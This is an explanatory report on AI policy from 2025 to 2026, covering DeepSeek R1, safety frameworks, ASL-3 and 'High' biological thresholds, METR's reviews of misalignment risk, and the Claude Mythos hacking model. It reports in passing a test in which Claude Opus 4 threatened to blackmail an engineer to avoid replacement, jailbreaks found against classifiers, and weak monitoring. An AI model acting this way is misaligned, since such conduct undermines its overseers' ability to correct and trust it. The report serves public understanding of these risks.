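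At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and compared it to Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project Trump had unveiled the week before the market fell. The European Commission announced €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. European leaders were therefore responding to American spending at least as much as to a Chinese model.

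Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He also linked the change to the government's plan for growth through AI, published a week before R1 came out (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The nearest he came to mentioning DeepSeek was a promise to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's remit still included the possibility that models themselves might become dangerous.

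The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had always been security. UKAuthority reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed by what he saw as a pivot away from safety. Both could be right, because the institute kept working on the gravest risks while the government dropped the word "safety", which had covered many other risks too.

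The change went further in the United States, where the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as ending the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. DeepSeek's influence shows more clearly in the AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought this was clearly aimed at the growing popularity of Chinese models. The plan also encouraged American companies to release open models, so that other countries would not come to rely on Chinese ones. It still supported safety research, calling for work on understanding, controlling and testing AI systems, but justified this mainly by the needs of defence and national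 security.

The most direct responses to DeepSeek were narrower. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January, Texas banned it from state employees' devices the next day, and Australia banned it from federal government devices in early February. All three were concerned about where users' data went rather than how well the model reasoned.

The aspects of R1 that mattered most for safety got less attention than the app's popularity and Nvidia's share price. A developer cannot take back a model it has released for download, and users can remove the model's safeguards. V3 had also nearly matched the leading models with about 3 × 10²⁴ training calculations, less than a third of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks.

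### China's response

R1 gave Chinese leaders confidence. A history of China's AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens its rules when it thinks China is behind and tightens them when it feels strong. ChatGPT convinced leaders that China had fallen behind, and in July 2023 regulators greatly softened a strict draft of their rules for generative AI. After R1, the government began to watch the industry more closely. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some of its staff had to hand in their passports. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules that require companies to label AI-generated content.

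The cycle is plausible, but it rests on only a few turns, and some of the evidence from 2025 is weak. China had required labels on synthetic media since January 2023, so the new rules extended an old policy. Leaders had also announced "AI+", their campaign to spread AI through the economy, in December 2024. In earlier periods, China's economy and its confidence in its technology rose and fell together, which makes it hard to tell which of them drove policy, but in 2025 they diverged. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, while state-owned companies and local governments, many of them in debt, led the rush to use DeepSeek's models.

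Chinese institutions were adopting the word "safety" while Washington was dropping it. Around the time of R1's release, 16 companies made commitments similar to those other companies had made at the Seoul summit. Weeks later, during the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. This trend began before R1, as the Communist Party had called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and it continued after R1's release.

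### Is there a race?

The *race narrative* is the claim that countries or companies are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind its strongest version. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leader improves faster than everyone else, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can then develop weapons and defences that leave its rivals helpless. If this is right, there is no benefit in coming second, and anyone who pauses for safety could lose everything. The argument also assumes that the winner can control its AI systems.

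Schumer described a race with a finishing line when he warned that China must not be first to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The AI Action Plan, as excerpted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a milder version, in which whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is a contest for customers and influence, which has no finishing line and in which more than one country can succeed. The urgency of the first version does not apply to the second, though politicians often talk as if it did.

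In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages cooperation. They also warned that a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of war, and that victory could give the winner too much power. In a later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter rules. The three see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they fear that the story could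 come true if it persuades China to start racing.

Their evidence is mostly about what China does in public, and some of it has weakened. DeepSeek employees have surrendered their passports, which is a step towards secrecy, and Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as his company's main objective.

Defenders of the race narrative can also point to real competition. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never a problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". China's 2017 plan called for AI to support military command, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a leader in AI might one day be able to make its advantage permanent. The disagreement is therefore narrower than his title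 suggests, and is about whether the Chinese government is now trying to win a race for that kind of advantage.

DeepSeek did little to settle the US debate over chip export controls. CSIS took R1 as a sign that China could innovate around the controls, but Amodei concluded that they mattered more than ever because a lead might become permanent. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted on 30 January that lawmakers and companies were already calling for stricter controls. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself that summer, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. It probably would not have allowed these sales if it had believed the strongest version of the race narrative.

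### DeepSeek and its rivals in late 2026

By late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, though they are some months behind the strongest American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash are very cheap to use. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents worked on a biology problem for a month and processed 75 billion *tokens*, or fragments of text, through DeepSeek's service. Most of these tokens were stored text that the agents reused, and the total cost at list prices was about $3,300.

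Chips are still the main constraint. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which makes the company less dependent on Nvidia. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

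American officials also attribute Chinese developers' progress to *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. One official told Reuters that this was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies can follow the American leaders closely but will find it hard to overtake them by distillation.

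## The danger thresholds that laboratories and laws set, 2023–2026

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had never used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight weeks later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent. Both companies had set out more than a year earlier what they would do if a model reached this level of risk. But each company judged its own model on ambiguous evidence, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the strictest promise in its policy.

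### How a safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a policy in which a developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a risk threshold for each, and says what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

The frameworks focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A criminal or terrorist could misuse a model that can help with weapons or hacking. Automated research is included because a model that speeds up its developer's work could lead to much more capable models before safeguards for them exist.

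Developers usually test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, to find out what it can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model, divides the tests into two groups. A *rule-out* test is fairly easy, and a model that fails it is safely below the threshold. A *rule-in* test is meant to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires a trial with human participants. Both of the 2025 models passed the easy tests but did not clearly pass the hard ones, so they were neither safely below the threshold nor shown to have crossed it.

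When a model crosses a threshold, or when the developer cannot show that it hasn't, the developer must strengthen its deployment safeguards, which make it harder for users to get dangerous help, and its security measures, which make it harder to steal the model's *weights*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them without any safeguards. Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels. Its models before Claude Opus 4 all ran under level 2 (ASL-2). Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant to withstand skilled attackers who do not work for a government.

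### Compute thresholds

Legislators wanted a test that a company could apply before training a model, so they chose the number of calculations used in training, usually called *compute*. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing serious risks unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add models below this threshold. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 12 days to reach it.

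California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training of the same model. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI had used it too, but set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

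The laws borrowed heavily from the companies' frameworks. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes these frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict this, because the frameworks were already worked out when legislators started looking for a proposal.

Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. A developer knows the figure in advance, a regulator can check it against the bill for chips, and small companies stay well under the threshold. Compute also roughly tracks ability, as Sutton's "bitter lesson" would suggest. But the relationship changes as methods improve. DeepSeek's V3, a capable model, used much less compute than the EU's threshold, and the extra training that made R1 much better at mathematics cost only about 5 per cent as much as V3's main run. A small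 model can also gain some of a large one's ability through distillation.

Compute also doesn't show what a model is good at. Two models trained with the same amount may differ widely in their knowledge of viruses, and a lawful science model may exceed the threshold while a dangerous specialised one stays below it. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU can adjust its threshold as technology changes, and in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

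### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

A model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests covered biology, and it relied on government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear ones.

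In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42 per cent, and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each group's score by the control group's to calculate *uplift*, which was 2.53 for Opus 4.

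According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable for such a small trial. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 points, and combining the extremes gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also could not have shown a model reaching 5, because the control group averaged 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

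The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic regarded a score below 50 per cent as safe and one above 80 per cent as a sign of ASL-3 ability. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Another virology test was no longer informative because an earlier Claude model had already beaten the human experts. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but every participant in the trial made critical errors.

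Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to apply the stronger protections to its next top model, whether or not tests had shown they were needed. It wanted practice before they became essential. When Anthropic announced the step, it had not yet determined whether that model, Opus 4, had crossed the threshold, and it said it might remove the protections if it concluded that the model had not.

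The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that reliably get past a model's defences, because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps and would have to get past the safeguards each time. It paid outside researchers to find such tricks and let vetted scientists apply for exemptions. Its security measures included a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out a model's weights, which are very large.

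Anthropic had also revised the policy on 14 May, eight days before the release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the security standard in the new version no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the weights. Whatever the merits of the change, it shows that a company that writes its own threshold can adjust it shortly before having to meet it.

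### ChatGPT Agent and the "High" classification, July 2025

OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs to finish a task, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition.

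The tests support this. When OpenAI tested the model on finding serious mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42 per cent. On a set of virology problems it did no better than its predecessors. It was better at finding and combining scattered information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven outside experts thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a fairly experienced person by months.

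OpenAI's previous models had been on the verge of High, and it justified the decision by arguing that several improvements, each too small to matter alone, could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a developer that waits for one release to make an obvious difference may never see it, but it also means that OpenAI chose when to treat the threshold as crossed.

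The company also had people without a background in biology answer questions about making two biological agents, once with ordinary search engines alone and once with ChatGPT Agent as well. With ChatGPT Agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent for one biological agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent for the other. Participants used a near-final version of the product with its safeguards in place, so the result is better evidence about those safeguards than about the underlying model. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect.

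Before this release, OpenAI could argue that its models were not capable enough to be a serious biological danger, but its case for releasing this model depended on the safeguards. A fast classifier checked every conversation for biology, and a slower model reviewed what it flagged. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Over four rounds of testing, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them.

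OpenAI classified a version of GPT-5 as High in biology the following month, and by August 2026 it was treating the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT as High in cybersecurity too.

### How much notice people took

The crossings made the news, mostly as part of a product launch. Fortune's (2025) article on ChatGPT Agent covered spreadsheets, travel bookings and slide decks before biological weapons. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), a newsletter item, appeared five days after the release. The trade press covered Anthropic's step, for example in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Much of the wider coverage of Claude Opus 4 focused instead on a test, described in the same system card, in which the model threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer who was going to replace it.

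On 19 July, two days after ChatGPT Agent's release, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model two days later. The mathematical story had a famous contest, a score and human competitors, while in the biological story OpenAI was not sure whether ChatGPT Agent had crossed the danger threshold. A few articles show how reporters framed the events, but measuring how much more attention the medal received would require counts of news stories or searches.

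Neither crossing seems to have produced a law. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, but Senator Scott Wiener had added its requirement to publish safety frameworks on 9 July, before ChatGPT Agent appeared. Wiener had also pushed a stricter bill through the legislature in 2024, which Newsom vetoed. Anthropic's step in May may have helped Wiener's case, but the law's connection to the company itself is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had played a key role in the law and had argued for a tougher version.

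### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. This was the strictest part of any company's framework. Anthropic did not have to decide whether to keep the promise in May 2025, because it had the ASL-3 protections ready. Supporters could fairly say that the threat of a pause encouraged it to prepare early.

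Anthropic dropped the promise from its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026. The new policy has a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, outside reviews of those reports, and an appendix of commitments that take competitors into account. According to Semafor, one executive had told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company preferred not to bind itself in advance. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

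The argument has some force, because if one company stops while others continue, the danger may not fall and the most cautious developer loses its influence. But it applies the race narrative to a company's own rules, and it makes the promise weakest under intense competition, when a pause would matter most. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth much.

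The dispute continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety over the previous year. One was its strict biological filtering, which he justified by saying Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

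Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Neither company slowed down because a model had crossed a threshold. The incidents were *warning shots*, events that reveal a danger before it has done great harm, and were more visible than a test score.

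### Outside reviews

The best argument for quiet crossings is that a dramatic one could involve people getting hurt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence and called its approach a model for others. Both companies strengthened their protections before anyone was known to have been hurt, whereas legislators passed rules on companion chatbots only after teenagers had died.

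On the other hand, a lack of disasters could also mean that the safeguards were weak and no capable attacker had tried them. Anthropic's own record gives some reason for doubt. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that summer the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the related chemical and biological risk. These classifiers were the main new safeguard of May 2025, and a gap in them can stay hidden unless somebody exploits it or looks for it.

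Trust in the developers' assessments then depends on outside reviewers, most prominently METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities; a test that a model passes easily does not show whether the model is below a threshold.

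Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, raised its estimate of the risk from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

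This reassurance is worrying because it weakens with each more capable model. It also undercuts the claim that crossing thresholds without incident shows the system is working, because if the risk is low mostly due to what models cannot yet do, the safeguards have not had their hardest test.

METR then looked at automated research, where it is harder than in biology to see whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public heard of this possible crossing nearly four months after mid-July. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) led with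 the speed of Anthropic's AI development, which was twice that of the year before.

Outside reviewers also face a trade-off between how much they can see and how much they can publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, and did neither. For the November work, METR had extensive access to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

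## Claude Mythos and the US government, April–July 2026

When Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent reached their developers' biological-risk thresholds in 2025, few people outside the field paid much attention. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, caused far more alarm. Anthropic thought the model so good at finding ways to break into software that it would not release it to the public. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an order on testing such models before release. Ten days after that, his administration barred foreigners from using two newer versions, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone until the government relented at the end of June. Officials had been planning some kind of testing before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model did not start all of this.

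### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Forrest's *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) reports that a *Fortune* article had leaked the existence of Mythos at the end of March. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) then described a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that attackers use. Mostly without human guidance, it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any developer whose models keep getting better at writing code will eventually face the same problem.

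A criminal who finds a software flaw before the company does can exploit it until the company fixes it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to catch up soon, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block dangerous requests, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to find and fix flaws in their own programs and in the open-source code many companies rely on. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs in April using Mythos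 than in the previous 15 months combined. That total does not show how many of the bugs were serious.

The best independent evidence of Mythos's hacking ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company's network that it thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts out of ten. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.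 Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the same simulation in six attempts out of ten, and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three out of ten.

### Doubts about the alarm

Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that one of the most frightening tests was run without a protection that real software would have. He also wrote that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or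 Just Hype?*, made a similar point with Anthropic's own figures. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, which he called solid incremental progress. But Mythos also failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, so the figures do not settle how large the step was.

Daniel Stenberg had more direct evidence, from a Mythos scan of curl, the data-transfer program whose development he leads. Curl runs on more than twenty billion phones, cars and other devices. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the scan results he received in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which his team accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had led to two to three hundred bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

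Stenberg's test was hard because volunteers and companies had searched curl's code for years and earlier AI tools had already found the easier bugs. He also thought the danger was real, and wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws and that any project that had not used them would probably find a huge number. He returned to the subject in *curl on OSS-Scanner* in November, when a new Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl and his team confirmed five. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

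Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that OpenAI had withheld its own model GPT-2 in 2019 because it might produce disinformation, and that society had since adjusted to much stronger models. The essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggested that Anthropic was building excitement about an unfinished product before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a share sale within a few months. But withholding Mythos also meant giving up income from it, and the British tests confirmed that the model was an advance, so Anthropic may have been worried about it even if the company also benefited from the publicity.

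The critics' strongest point was that Mythos was one step in a trend, but this is not very reassuring, because if other models are close behind, withholding one protects defenders only until competitors catch up. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported on 22 May that in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, GPT-5.5 had been almost as capable as Mythos. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, treated the model as "one signal in a broader trajectory" and estimated that Chinese developers were seven or eight months behind.

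### From drug-style approval to a voluntary order

The US government was on bad terms with Anthropic when the news broke. Talks with the Pentagon had collapsed in February because Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bailey called the result a self-inflicted blind spot, since a company can hardly keep officials informed about its next model while they treat it like a foreign adversary. Officials still had some information, because Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with them before it announced the model.

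Companies with early access then warned that Mythos could endanger critical infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei in April, and around the end of the month the White House cyber office met with technology companies and trade groups.

The Trump administration, though it disliked regulation, may have been planning to test AI systems before Mythos came out. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two people who described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments. One of them said the plan was being developed before Mythos's release. That timing rests on one anonymous source, but other evidence is consistent with it. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, described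 Mythos as having sped up existing efforts. Anthropic and OpenAI were already letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models, and President Biden's revoked order had required companies to report their own test results.

The older Pentagon plan covered models that governments use, while the eventual order covered models headed for public release. Mythos therefore probably broadened the plan as well as speeding it up. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal already existed when the issue gained attention, and that attention changed the proposal's purpose.

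On 5 May the Commerce Department extended its voluntary tests to Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order that would bar developers from releasing future models until they were proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the American market until its maker has shown in trials that it is safe and effective. By that evening Wiles had distanced the White House from the idea, writing that the government was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Bailey thought the comparison with drugs was poor because medicines are stable products, whereas an AI model can behave differently in use than in tests.

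The draft order that followed was much milder. Developers could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Departments argued over who would be in charge, with Commerce wanting to keep its lead in testing and the intelligence agencies wanting the job. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that a technology industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws.

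Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already on their way to Washington. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after hearing from Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as his adviser on AI. Sacks feared that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice, or that a later president would make them compulsory. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump justified the delay by the race with China, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

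Other Trump supporters wanted more regulation. More than 60 of them, including the former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for compulsory tests and government approval before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll on 22 May in which 87 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, so the poll is not neutral, but Kahn notes that many other polls had found most Republicans fearful about AI.

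Trump privately signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the full text, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares it with the draft.

| | Hassett's proposal, 6 May | Draft, 21 May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Unclear whether compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
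| Before release | Proof that the model is safe | Up to 90 days of government access | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Commerce Department's part | Not specified | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

Some in the industry had wanted to cut the period to 14 days. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to selected partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the order does not require them to hand over unreleased models. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

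Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions of the order nearly identical. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". According to Rocco, in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the White House "officially Mythos-pilled" and asked Congress to make the protections mandatory.

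### The ban of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)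 described the order as unprecedented, and the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined its legal basis. Officials had used export controls, which govern what leaves the country, to stop a product that Americans were also using. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not establish any licensing of releases.

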